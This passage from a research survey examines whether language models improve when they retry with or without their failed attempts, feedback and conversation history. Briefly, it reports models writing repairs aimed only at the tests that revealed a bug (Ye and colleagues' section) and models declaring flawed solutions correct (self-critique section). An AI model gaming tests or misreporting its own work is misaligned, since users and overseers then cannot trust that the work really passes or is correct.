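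The content that helped Qwen was also simple, mostly a sign that its proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version. Of the 22 additional theorems it proved with the true error message, 17 were among the 50 whose failed proofs had used that syntax. DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its error messages, perhaps because most of them were about names that the Lean library had since changed, and the model may not have learned the new ones.

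*ReAPO* (2026) reports evidence that feedback helps. On competition mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, chains of up to two attempts, in which the second followed a verified failure, matched the success rate of 2,048 fresh attempts with about 1.7 times fewer responses. At very small budgets, fresh attempts were still competitive. The paper is about training models to retry, and a model trained this way may make better use of a failure than the models in the placebo experiments did.

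### Keeping or clearing the conversation

In *A-PROS*, Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the record. In their system, one model writes programs for contest problems, and a second, the critic, reads each failure and suggests a correction. The ablation used 47 Codeforces problems of intermediate difficulty, with one initial submission and up to three corrections per problem. In one condition, the models kept the whole conversation. In the other, the researchers cleared it before each correction but kept the latest verdict and the critic's latest hint in the prompt.

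With GPT-5 as the writer and DeepSeek-R1 as the critic, the first submission solved 10 problems. After four submissions, the system had solved 19 problems (40.4%) with the conversation kept and 14 (29.8%) with it cleared. With GPT-4 as the writer, the totals were 12 and 8.

A difference of five problems is weak evidence. The reported p-value of 0.063 matches a result in which the two conditions differed on exactly five problems, all favouring the kept conversation. If the conditions were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur one time in sixteen. Tabassum and colleagues estimate that a test of this size had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real effect as large as the one they measured. They also write in their introduction that the conditions differed on 16 problems, which is impossible if the totals differ by five, because an odd difference requires an odd number of differing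 problems.

They put more weight on error repetition, the share of corrections that failed with the same verdict as the previous submission, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". Keeping the conversation reduced it from 42% to 12% with GPT-5 and from 41% to 14% with GPT-4. On the larger set of 200 problems, 43% of this GPT-5 system's failures were wrong answers and about 23% ran out of time, so even unrelated failures would have the same verdict about a quarter of the time. The 12% rate is lower than that, which suggests that keeping the conversation steered GPT-5 away from its last kind of failure. But a low rate doesn't show that a model is getting closer to a solution, because it could avoid repeating a verdict just by alternating between slow programs and wrong ones.

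Both conditions included the latest verdict and hint, so the gain, if it is real, came from something older in the conversation. Possible sources include the earlier programs, the earlier hints and the critic's own memory, which the researchers also cleared. Tabassum and colleagues conclude that persistent context, rather than repeated submission, explains the additional improvement. But attempts in the cleared condition still followed the latest verdict and hint, so they were not fresh attempts. With 21.3% of problems solved at the first attempt, four independent attempts could have solved up to 62%, depending on how much the problems varied in difficulty, so the experiment can't establish that either form of feedback beats starting again.

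### Feedback from users and tutors

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, controlled for the extra attempt by giving every model exactly one revision, with or without feedback. They started from 500 good answers to difficult user questions and had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in each, in four ways. For example, it changed an instruction to install a program only if the user is an administrator, so that it said to install the program only if the user is not an administrator.

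Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B repaired 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. The results from real conversations are less reliable because the model that graded the repairs agreed only weakly with human graders there, though it agreed well on the planted errors.

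Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini compare Qwen's revisions with and without feedback, using cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini preferred the fixed version 88% of the time on questions where it could fix the error unaided, and 72% on questions where it had needed feedback itself. Gemini seems to be worse at recognising a fix when it can't make that fix alone. This fits the explanation that feedback supplies information the model lacks, since a model that could spot the error by rereading would have less need for a user to point it out.

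The simulated feedback ranged from a bare verdict to the correction itself, so results for the different strengths need separate reporting.

With help from human tutors, o1 solved 17 of 18 programming problems that it had previously failed, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o solved none. Hosain and Morol (2025), in *Can Multi-turn Self-refined Single Agent LMs with Retrieval Solve Hard Coding Problems?*, selected the problems from university programming contests. All three models had failed to solve them with any of ten prompting methods. Expert programmers then discussed the problems with each model, which could write up to three programs per problem.

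Extra attempts can't plausibly explain o1's result. If the ten methods count as ten attempts, *p* could have been as high as 26% for each problem. At that rate, three programs per problem would have solved about 11 of the 18, and the chance of solving 17 or more would have been about one in a thousand. The conversations must have helped, but it is harder to establish how much of the solution they contained.

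### When does a hint supply the solution?

Hosain and Morol's rules barred the tutors from giving the correct algorithm, pointing out the exact lines that were wrong, or explaining the problem. The tutors could mention useful concepts or data structures, work through an example, and say in general terms where the program went wrong. In the published example, the task is to decide whether a damaged floor can be tiled in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. The tutor rejected o1's program and suggested working through a small case. o1 concluded that the floor in that case could not be tiled, the tutor confirmed this, and o1's next program was correct.

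None of these messages contains an algorithm. But o1 learned from the confirmation that its new reading of the problem was right, which it couldn't have learned from an ordinary error message. GPT-4 and GPT-4o failed even with the tutors' help, so o1 must have contributed something, though that could have been skill at implementing an idea rather than at learning from its mistakes.

A hint that picks out one of *m* equally likely possibilities can make a model at most *m* times as likely to succeed as it would be if it guessed the hint. The guess would be right one time in *m*, so the model's chance of success by guessing is at least 1/*m* of its chance with the hint. If a tutor names the right one of 30 standard techniques, success could become thirty times as likely even if the model learns nothing from its failed program.

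This suggests two controls for any experiment with hints. One gives the model the list of techniques and lets it try each in a separate fresh attempt. The other puts the tutor's messages in a fresh prompt without the failed programs. If the model still succeeds in the second control, the messages were sufficient and the failures helped only by prompting the tutor to write them.

### Self-critique without outside information

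When a model criticises its own answer without outside feedback, no one can reveal the solution to it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on this method. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often fail to improve their reasoning this way. Other critics argued that some reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. If a model revises only the answers marked wrong, it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one, so even careless revision raises the score.

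Several later results support the sceptics. On competition mathematics, Gu and colleagues asked reasoning models either to "re-answer" the question or to look for problems in their previous answer and improve it. Re-answering worked better, and some Qwen3 models became less accurate over the rounds when asked to look for problems. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding by the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 that models tend to declare their own solutions correct despite clear errors. In *ATLAS* (2026), a version of Self-Refine stopped after one round on most questions because the critic had accepted the first draft. In graph colouring, GPT-4 had the opposite fault and rejected almost everything. Neither kind of critic gives the model much help in deciding which answers to revise.

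Stav and colleagues found that the result depends on the task. The gains were clearest on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Like graph colouring, these can be hard to solve but are easy to check. The table compares the first answer with the revised one. The last column gives the highest success rate that two independent attempts could reach with a perfect checker, if each succeeded as often as the first answer.

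| Model | First answer | After revision | Two fresh attempts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 99.9% |

These models almost never abandoned a correct solution, losing at most 2.1 points this way, so they were much better at checking than GPT-4 was in 2023. But for every model except Mistral Large, the gain is about what a second attempt and a good checker could provide. This ceiling is only a rough guide, because Stav and colleagues did not test a second fresh attempt and ran the models at temperature 0. Mistral Large's result is the best sign in the table that a model learned something from its first answer.

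The gains were smaller where answers are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, revision added between 1.2 and 7.0 points, compared with 3 to 30 on the satisfiability problems. The gains were statistically significant for DeepSeek V3.1 (13.5% to 20.0%) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (16.5% to 23.5%), but not for the other three models. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 11.0% of all answers but changed 8.5% from right to wrong, so its new errors offset more than three quarters of its corrections. Across a varied set of reasoning tasks, the average gain was larger on tasks whose answers were easier to verify. Self-critique seems to work mostly as selection, and it works about as well as the model can verify its own answers.

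### A design that would isolate the cause

To separate the explanations, an experiment could compare six conditions on the same problems, with the same model and the same sound verifier:

- fresh attempts
- the failed attempts without their scores
- the failed attempts with shuffled scores
- another model's failed attempts, with their true scores and errors
- a summary of the errors, without the attempts
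- the full record of attempts, scores and errors

The table shows what each contrast means and the nearest result for Qwen in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, which uses error messages instead of scores. Those results come from equal numbers of attempts.

| Contrast | What a difference would identify | Nearest result for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and fresh attempts | Whether the record is worth its cost | 40 and 45 |
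| Attempts without scores and fresh attempts | The effect of seeing failures without being told what was wrong | 18 and 45 |
| Full record and attempts without scores | The effect of adding feedback, true or not | 40 and 18 |
| Full record and shuffled scores | The effect of the feedback being true | 40 and 27 |
| Full record and another model's attempts | Whether the failures have to be the model's own | No counterpart |
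| Full record and error summary | What the attempts add to the facts about them | 40 and 41 |
| Error summary and fresh attempts | The value of the facts alone | 41 and 45 |

If the model infers something from the record, it should solve more problems with the full record than with the error summary or in fresh attempts, and shuffling the scores should remove that advantage. If another model's attempts helped just as much, the model would be learning about the problem rather than about its own mistakes.

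Some of these conditions are easy to get wrong. Shuffling should move scores between attempts at the same problem, so that the prompt contains the same numbers attached to the wrong attempts. The shuffled feedback must also be false. For 37 of DeepSeek-Prover's theorems, the supposedly false error had exactly the same text as the true one. The other model's attempts should match the originals in length and score without being near copies. Near copies were a problem in *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which replaced a model's failed action with a variation on the same action. A program should write the error summary, because a summary by the model under test would already contain that model's inferences.

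All six conditions should have the same total token budget and stop at the first verified success. In the 64-attempt chains of *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a prompt with the full record averaged about 9,100 tokens for Qwen, compared with 115 for a fresh one. If each reply took 1,000 tokens, one attempt with the record would use as many tokens as nine fresh attempts. With 200,000 tokens per chain, attempts with the full record trailed fresh attempts by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. The Qwen figure is uncertain because there were only 11 problems per model. The success rate per attempt is worth reporting too, because a record may improve the next attempt but not enough to justify the extra tokens.

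The model should have failed the problems many times, and the fresh attempts used for comparison must be new. İşcan's models had failed every task eight times, yet they solved 9% of the tasks in four more fresh attempts. If two conditions disagree on a fifth of the problems, the comparison also needs about 155 problems, three times as many as the A-ProS ablation used, for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

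*DeFAb* (2026) plans a smaller experiment of this kind with seven-billion-parameter models. Two groups will each make one revision under identical limits, but only one group will see the verifier's feedback. Verma and İşcan also tested small models, and the Lean experiments turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so the full comparison would be most informative with a leading reasoning model that can think at length about its failures.

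## When do failed attempts make the next attempt worse?

In the Lean experiments, Qwen did much worse after seeing its own failed proof of a theorem, but not after seeing a failed proof of a different theorem. The harm therefore came from something specific to the failed attempt at that theorem. Copying is a likely cause, since language models tend to repeat text in their context, even when it is a failed attempt that they need to avoid repeating.

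### Copying a call that has just failed

*Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, measures this tendency in small models that work as agents, carrying out a task by writing one tool call after another. A tool call is a short command that a program runs, such as one that adds an event to a calendar. When a call fails, most agent software adds the call and its error message to the transcript and lets the model continue. Gumaan asked whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

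Let *C* be the context before the call, *a* the call that fails and *e* its error message, and let π(*a* | *C*) be the probability that the model writes exactly *a* next. The *corrective gain* of the record is

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*).

The gain is positive if the record makes a repeat less likely. If the record instead raises the probability of a repeat from 1% to 4%, the gain is log(0.01/0.04), or −1.39 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

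To find out why a gain is negative, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, *n*, that reveals neither success nor failure. The loss, −*G*, is then the sum of two terms:

copying term = log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*) − log π(*a* | *C*)

meaning term = log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *e*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *n*)

The copying term is the effect of having the call in the transcript. The meaning term is the further effect of the message that the call failed. The meaning term should be strongly negative for a model that makes good use of error messages.

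Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each failed call was a correct call with one fault added, such as a missing argument. The gain was negative for every model. On average, the record raised the log-probability of the failed call by 17.4 nats, and the copying term accounted for 83% of that. The meaning term was small and positive, so the error messages made the model slightly more likely to repeat the failed call, perhaps because they included the names of the tool and the faulty argument.

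A rise of 17.4 nats multiplies a probability by about 35 million, but the probability of any exact string is usually tiny, so comparing the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones is more informative. Among these four candidates, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, and the final share ranged from 0.25 to 0.88 across models. When the models always chose the most likely token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, and two of the six never did.

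Three of the models also repaired faulty Python functions, with real error messages from the interpreter. The messages made a repeat slightly less likely, so even small models can use an error message, but the copying term was typically about 60 times larger. In the office tasks, shorter and more detailed versions of the message each changed the log-probability of a repeat by less than 0.3 nats, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls changed it by less than 0.1. A second identical failure in the transcript added 3.3 nats.

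### Deleting, describing or blocking the failed call

Gumaan planted the faults used in these measurements. In a further test, a 0.5-billion-parameter model acted freely on 24 office tasks, taking up to six steps per task and always choosing the most likely token. The table compares six ways of handling its failed calls.

| After a failed call | Tasks solved, of 24 | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Runs that end in a loop |
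|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Keep both and add "do not repeat" | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Replace the call with a description of the error | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Delete the failed step | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Keep both and block the exact string | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Use the description and block the string | 8 | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure produced by far the most repetition because it restored the context in which the model made the mistake, and a model that always chooses the most likely token makes the same choice in the same context. If it writes the same call five times, four of the five are repeats, which gives the 80% in the table. This result doesn't conflict with the experiments in which fresh attempts beat feedback, because those attempts were random samples, so each one could differ from the failed one.

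The other remedies reduced repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks. When the software blocked one failed call, the model retried it with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the task needed a call, a problem that editing the transcript can't fix. With the "do not repeat" instruction, the model solved four more tasks, but the effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's text contradicts its table in places. For example, the text reports that the description raised success, but the table shows a drop from ten tasks to eight.

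### Do larger models have the same problem?

Among Gumaan's models, the larger ones in each family copied less but were no better at reading error messages. A straight line fitted to the six results reaches zero gain at 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan warns against relying on the extrapolation. Wolf and colleagues found that bigger models fall into fewer reasoning loops, which also suggests that the harm shrinks with size, but doesn't show at what size it ends.

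Seeing a failed attempt can still severely hurt the next one when the model has seven billion parameters. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had a model of this size write programs for a simulated robot arm. They collected 252 failures and allowed up to five retries for each, with every retry starting from the original scene. When the model wrote new programs from the original prompt, it recovered 68.3% of the failures. When the prompt also included short advice, chosen from a fixed list according to the type of failure, it recovered 85.3%. When the model received the same advice but also saw its failed program and had to edit it, it recovered only 21.4%. The instruction to edit may explain part of the drop, since it was added along with the failed program.

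The advice helped as general guidance rather than as a diagnosis of the specific failure. Advice that Aphale and Singh took from a different kind of failure worked just as well, with a recovery rate of 86.1%. Bad advice reduced recovery in one task, where the robot had to grip a nut by its rim but the standard advice was to grip objects at the centre. Recovery fell from 97.5% with plain retries to 82.5% with the advice.

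The best evidence on stronger models shows no such harm. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on real bugs in Python projects and retried every failure from the original files. With gpt-5.4-mini, plain retries fixed 29.8% of 181 failures, and retries with the failed transcript in the prompt fixed 39.2%. With the larger gpt-5.4, adding the transcript raised the share fixed from 43.5% to 54.1% of 85 failures. Neither gain is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the smaller model's gain runs from −0.5 to +18.9 points, which rules out all but a very small harm. The interval for the larger model starts at −8.9 points, so moderate harm remains possible.

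Ye and colleagues did find a different problem with showing the transcript. They counted a bug as fixed if the code passed the tests that had revealed it, and later ran each project's full set of tests. Among gpt-5.4-mini's successful retries, 11 of the 71 with the transcript failed other tests that the official fix passes, compared with 3 of the 54 plain retries. Seeing how the last attempt failed certain tests may encourage a model to write code aimed only at those tests.

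### A model of contamination over several attempts

If a failed attempt raises the error rate even slightly at each step, the effect compounds over a long task. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this idea into a formula. An attempt consists of *T* steps and succeeds only if all of them do. Each step fails with probability ε₀ in the first attempt and with a higher probability, ε₁, in every later one, because the context then contains a failure. The chances of success per attempt are therefore *p*₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T* at first and *p*₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T* afterwards, and the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

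1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)^(*K*−1).

With ten steps and a 2% error rate per step, the first attempt succeeds 82% of the time. If contamination makes errors 7.1 times as likely, the rate per step becomes 14.2% and each later attempt succeeds only 22% of the time. At least one of three attempts then succeeds 89% of the time, compared with 99% if all three start clean.

The figure of 7.1 comes from a single pair of published results. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* evaluates a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests to check each repair. The agent resolved 76.1% of the issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt at every issue had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have resolved 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to contamination and solves the formula for *p*₁, getting 11.3%. With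 an assumed eight steps per attempt, the error rates per step are 3.4% and 23.9%, a ratio of 7.1.

Yang reports that the model fits the data with an error below 0.001. But the model has one free parameter and only one number to fit, so it would have fitted any result between 76.1% and 98.6% equally well.

Unequal difficulty explains the same figures without any contamination. Suppose each attempt has a 94% chance of success on 81% of the issues and no chance on the rest. One attempt then resolves 76% of the issues and three resolve 81%, even if every attempt starts clean. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang finds that assuming equal, independent chances overestimates success by 37 and 35 points for two other agents that made five fresh attempts per issue, and attributes this to differences in difficulty. The Verdent results don't rule out the same explanation.

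Even when every retry starts fresh, a model's average success rate can overstate how many issues it would solve within several attempts. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, gave two models five fresh attempts at each of seven issues from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 29 of its 35 attempts, which would imply 99.5% success within three attempts if all issues were equally hard. But it solved five issues every time, one four times and one never, so three attempts would solve only 86% of them. The overestimate was 4 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose successes were less concentrated.

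The results of Ye and colleagues allow a more direct check. gpt-5.4-mini succeeded on 60% of first attempts but only 30% of clean retries of its failures, because the failures were mostly on harder bugs. With eight steps per attempt, Yang's formula would turn this drop into an error ratio of 2.2, and the corresponding gpt-5.4 results into 3.8. The true ratio was 1 for both models, because the retry prompts contained no failed attempt.

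Verdent also does not state whether later attempts could see earlier ones. It describes the attempts only as up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue, and mentions that developers often work through trials and rollbacks. If later attempts could not see earlier ones, contamination explains none of the gap.

Yang's theorem that clean restarts always do better follows directly from the assumption that ε₁ is greater than ε₀, so it is not evidence that clearing the context helps. Another theorem is meant to give the best number of steps per attempt for a fixed budget, but its proof contains a sign error. With the sign corrected, the formula gives the number of steps that is worst under the proof's own approximation. The model is still useful for calculating how much harm contamination would do, if someone first measures ε₁ by comparing kept and cleared contexts on the same tasks.

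### Resisting good feedback

A failed attempt could also hold a model back by leading it to repeat a wrong answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested this under nearly ideal conditions. After each wrong answer, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. This second model had access to the correct answer, the full solution where one existed, and all earlier attempts. A filter hid the final answer wherever the explanation revealed it. The first model then tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

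The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) on nine sets of questions. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what the model would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15 to 25% below that level. Another model, o4-mini, classified Claude's remaining errors on four of the question sets. Depending on the set, it attributed 63 to 100% of them to Claude not following clear, accurate feedback. Human checkers agreed with its labels 96% of the time.

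Good feedback still helped. The largest Llama model, Maverick, reached a final AIME score of 73.3% with detailed explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only whether its answers were correct. The experiment did not include fresh attempts for comparison, and accuracy could not fall because every correct answer was kept. It therefore can't show directly that the history made later attempts worse.

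The multiple-choice results suggest that failed attempts did make later ones worse. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, random guessing would get 94% right within ten tries, and never repeating a rejected option would get all of them right within four. Maverick, told only whether each answer was right, reached about 86%. On other multiple-choice sets, models kept returning to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. Running Maverick at temperature 0 probably contributed, since only the growing history could then change its answer.

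The researchers tried two remedies. Raising the temperature gradually from round to round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Also drawing 25 answers per round and discarding those that repeated an earlier wrong answer helped more, but neither remedy closed the gap to the target.

*Feedback Friction* found that models' resistance to correction did not depend on how familiar the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia page views, or on how many steps a problem needed. Different models also got stuck on different questions. The first version of the paper ruled out overconfidence as a cause because the average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer did not predict how much the model improved. The published version reversed this conclusion using semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Models were more likely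 to resist correction when their answers nearly all agreed.

Confidence may also help explain why the newer Gemini 3 Flash used feedback so well in the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The model had planted the errors itself, so it had no reason to favour them over the correct answer.

### A fresh conversation with the old files

If a stale conversation holds an agent back, replacing it should help even when the agent's work stays in place. Jain and Vedam tested this on four hard software issues. Their agent often broke down after many steps and wrote three malformed tool calls in a row, which normally ended the attempt. In half of 40 attempts, the software instead kept the edited files and replaced the conversation at that point with a new one containing the original issue and a short summary of those files.

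| Outcome | Normal, of 20 | Fresh conversation, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 | 0 |
| Ended by malformed calls | 18 | 0 |
| Ran out of its 60 calls | 1 | 20 |

Starting a fresh conversation eliminated one kind of failure, but every attempt then used up its budget, and costs rose by 57%. Wrong edits may have remained in the files, so the agent may not have had a clean start. With a success rate of about one in twenty, the experiment was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, it shows that fixing a visible symptom of a bad context does not necessarily bring an agent closer to a solution.

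Jain and Vedam then tried to produce working repairs from the failed ones. They automatically merged pairs of failed repairs, which produced 19 candidates for testing, and none passed. For each of the four issues, they also gave a model all the failed repairs, labelled as failures, and a clean copy of the project. The model solved none of the issues, although each of its repairs passed at least 90% of the relevant tests. It had only 12 calls per issue, and no fresh attempt had solved any of these issues within 12 calls either, so the test is weak evidence about what a longer attempt could do with the same material.

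### Keeping, summarizing or clearing the record

Clearing a record is only worthwhile if a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of success. Jain and Vedam make this precise for an agent that is partway through a task. Let *q* be the chance that it succeeds if it continues, and *p* the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining budget. A monitor correctly stops a share τ of the attempts that would have failed and wrongly stops a share φ of those that would have succeeded. Restarting after each alarm changes the success rate by

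(1 − *q*)τ*p* − *q*φ(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the monitor is right 90% of the time. Using it lowers the success rate by 5 points if a fresh attempt has no chance of succeeding, and raises the rate by 35 points if a fresh attempt has an 80% chance. The best time to restart also depends on the model. Restarting after 16 of 30 calls raised Luna's estimated success rate from 82.9% to 85.1%, but the gain disappeared on new issues. The same rule cut DeepSeek's estimated rate from 68.6% to 26.3% because many of its successes came after the sixteenth call.

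For small models, the results favour removing the failed attempt and changing the prompt in some other way, or at least sampling at random. Keeping the full record is easier to justify with stronger models. Ye and colleagues found no clear harm from it, and keeping the conversation may have helped in the A-ProS experiment.

Summaries avoid verbatim copying, but they can preserve a wrong diagnosis. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), agents that had failed a visual puzzle wrote an account of the failure and a plan for the next attempt. In all 24 accounts, the agent attributed the failure to problems carrying out or observing its moves, such as a missing screenshot. In 15, it planned to continue or retest its previous idea, and no account included a different one. Ye and colleagues found that the model fixed no more bugs with lessons it had written than with the transcripts they summarized, and writing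 the lessons took an extra call. One possible advantage of the lessons was that only 3 of 67 successful repairs broke other tests. A description written by a program, like the one Gumaan used, can't introduce the model's own misreading, but it contains only what the program can detect.

No single retry policy is best in every case, even among current models. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to six attempts at tasks on web pages (MiniWoB) and in a simulated online shop (WebShop). The table shows the share of tasks solved with clean retries, with Reflexion's written lessons from each failure, and with a scheduler described below.

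| Tasks and model | Clean retries | Reflexion | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0% | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0% | 55.0% | 56.0% |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0% | 46.0% | 58.0% |

Reflexion's lessons helped two models and seem to have hurt the third, although both of the third model's losses are small enough to be chance. Bai and colleagues ran a separate experiment with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and varied how often the agent saw its lessons. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agent solved 76.1% when it always saw them, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when it saw them before about three quarters of its retries. When it always saw the lessons, it solved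 15 tasks that it missed without them, but missed 13 that it solved without them. Some of these differences are luck, but they are a reason to make some retries with the lessons and some without.

The scheduler is designed to do this. After each failure, a language model lists several approaches, divides the remaining attempts among them and chooses one to try next. In one shopping task, it allocated three of the five remaining attempts to a different product, two to checking other options for the current one, and none to repeating the failed purchase. The next attempt succeeded. The scheduler beat clean retries in all six settings, though the difference was not significant in the two with GLM-4.7-FlashX. Bai and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation between attempts.

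## What separates reasoning from enumeration, and which tests detect it?

Letting a model retry can raise its success rate without showing how it finds its answers. The model may work out why its attempts failed, or it may try candidates until a checker accepts one. The eight queens puzzle shows how these methods differ and how easily one turns into the other.

### Four ways to place eight queens

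The task is to put eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The puzzle has 92 solutions, and the chance of guessing one at random depends on what the solver knows before it starts.

| What the solver knows in advance | Candidates | Random tries per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the number of queens | 4,426,165,368 | 48 million |
| Each column holds one queen | 16,777,216 | 182,000 |
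| Each row and each column holds one queen | 40,320 | 438 |

A solver that proposes full boards and tests them one by one is *enumerating*, whichever row of the table it starts from. Each failure rules out only that board. With a little reasoning before the search, the solver can rule out many boards at once. Two queens in the same column always clash, so it can discard over 99% of the boards without testing any of them.

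*Heuristic search* also tests candidates one at a time, but in a better order. A solver might start from a random board and repeatedly move the queen attacked by the most others. This often works quickly, but it doesn't rule out the boards the solver skips.

*Inference that prunes* rules out whole classes of boards with certainty. Queens on the first square of the first row and the second square of the second row share a diagonal, so all 720 ways of filling the other rows and columns fail. A solver that adds queens row by row, and backs up whenever a row has no safe square, finds all 92 solutions after building only 2,056 clash-free boards, most of them incomplete.

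A *general construction* needs no search. On a board with an even number of rows *n*, one such construction puts the queen in row *i* of the top half in column 2*i* (columns 2, 4, 6 and so on) and the queen in row *n*/2 + *j* in column 2*j* − 1 (columns 1, 3, 5 and so on). Two queens share a diagonal only if row minus column, or row plus column, is the same for both. Row minus column is negative throughout the top half and positive throughout the bottom half. Row plus column is 3*i* in the top half and *n*/2 + 3*j* − 1 in the bottom half, and these can match only if *n*/2 − 1 is a multiple of 3. The rule therefore solves a board with a million rows as easily as one with ten. It fails on the ordinary chessboard, where *n*/2 − 1 is 3, so eight queens need a modified rule.

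These are points on a scale, and most solvers combine several of them. Recall is not on the scale, because a model that has read a solution to eight queens can write it down without searching or inferring anything.

### Is guided search already reasoning?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, argued in their 1975 Turing Award lecture that intelligent systems solve problems by search. Such a system generates structures of symbols and modifies them until one is a solution. In their account, intelligence keeps the search from growing exponentially by using knowledge, rather than blind trial and error, to choose what to try next. On this view, heuristic search is a form of reasoning, and a better reasoner wastes fewer steps.

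*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) describes language models in terms of heuristic search. The model proposes next steps and estimates how promising they are, while a separate program decides which to pursue. In this account, an ordinary chain of thought follows a single path, and Reflexion and Self-Refine, which revise complete answers, are local search. If this is right, the only question is how well a model's search was guided, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model searched or reasoned.

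The opposing view is that solving a problem through search isn't enough to count as reasoning. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) cites the extreme case of generating random tokens, which would eventually solve any problem that has a verifier, but which nobody would call reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) also separate correct answers from understanding in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They barred models from using tools on their puzzles because a correct answer from a standard program wouldn't show whether the model understood the problem.

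Both sides can agree on every step a solver took and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning. Drawing the line at pruning is useful in practice because it leads to a prediction. A solver that has ruled out a class of candidates should never propose one of them again, whereas a solver that merely prefers other candidates may return to them. Sharon also uses "pruning" for dropping branches that look unpromising, but this can discard the solution and belongs with heuristic search.

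### Four tests that need only answers and counts

The simplest test compares the number of candidates a solver tried with the number that random choice would need. If a solver places one queen in each row and column and never repeats a board, random choice needs about 434 tries on average to solve eight queens. A solver that regularly succeeds within twenty must be doing something better. How much better depends on the baseline, which rises to about 48 million tries if the queens can go on any squares. The count also misses any boards that the model rejects in its chain of thought, and a model that remembers a solution needs only one try.

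Another test is to make the problem larger. *BeyondBench* (2025), one of a group of benchmarks that do this with newly generated problems, notes that the density of solutions to the queens puzzle drops quickly as the board grows. For ten queens, *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) counts 724 solutions among the 3,628,800 arrangements with one queen per row and column. Random choice therefore takes about 5,000 tries per solution, eleven times as many as for eight queens, while a general construction only has to place two more queens.

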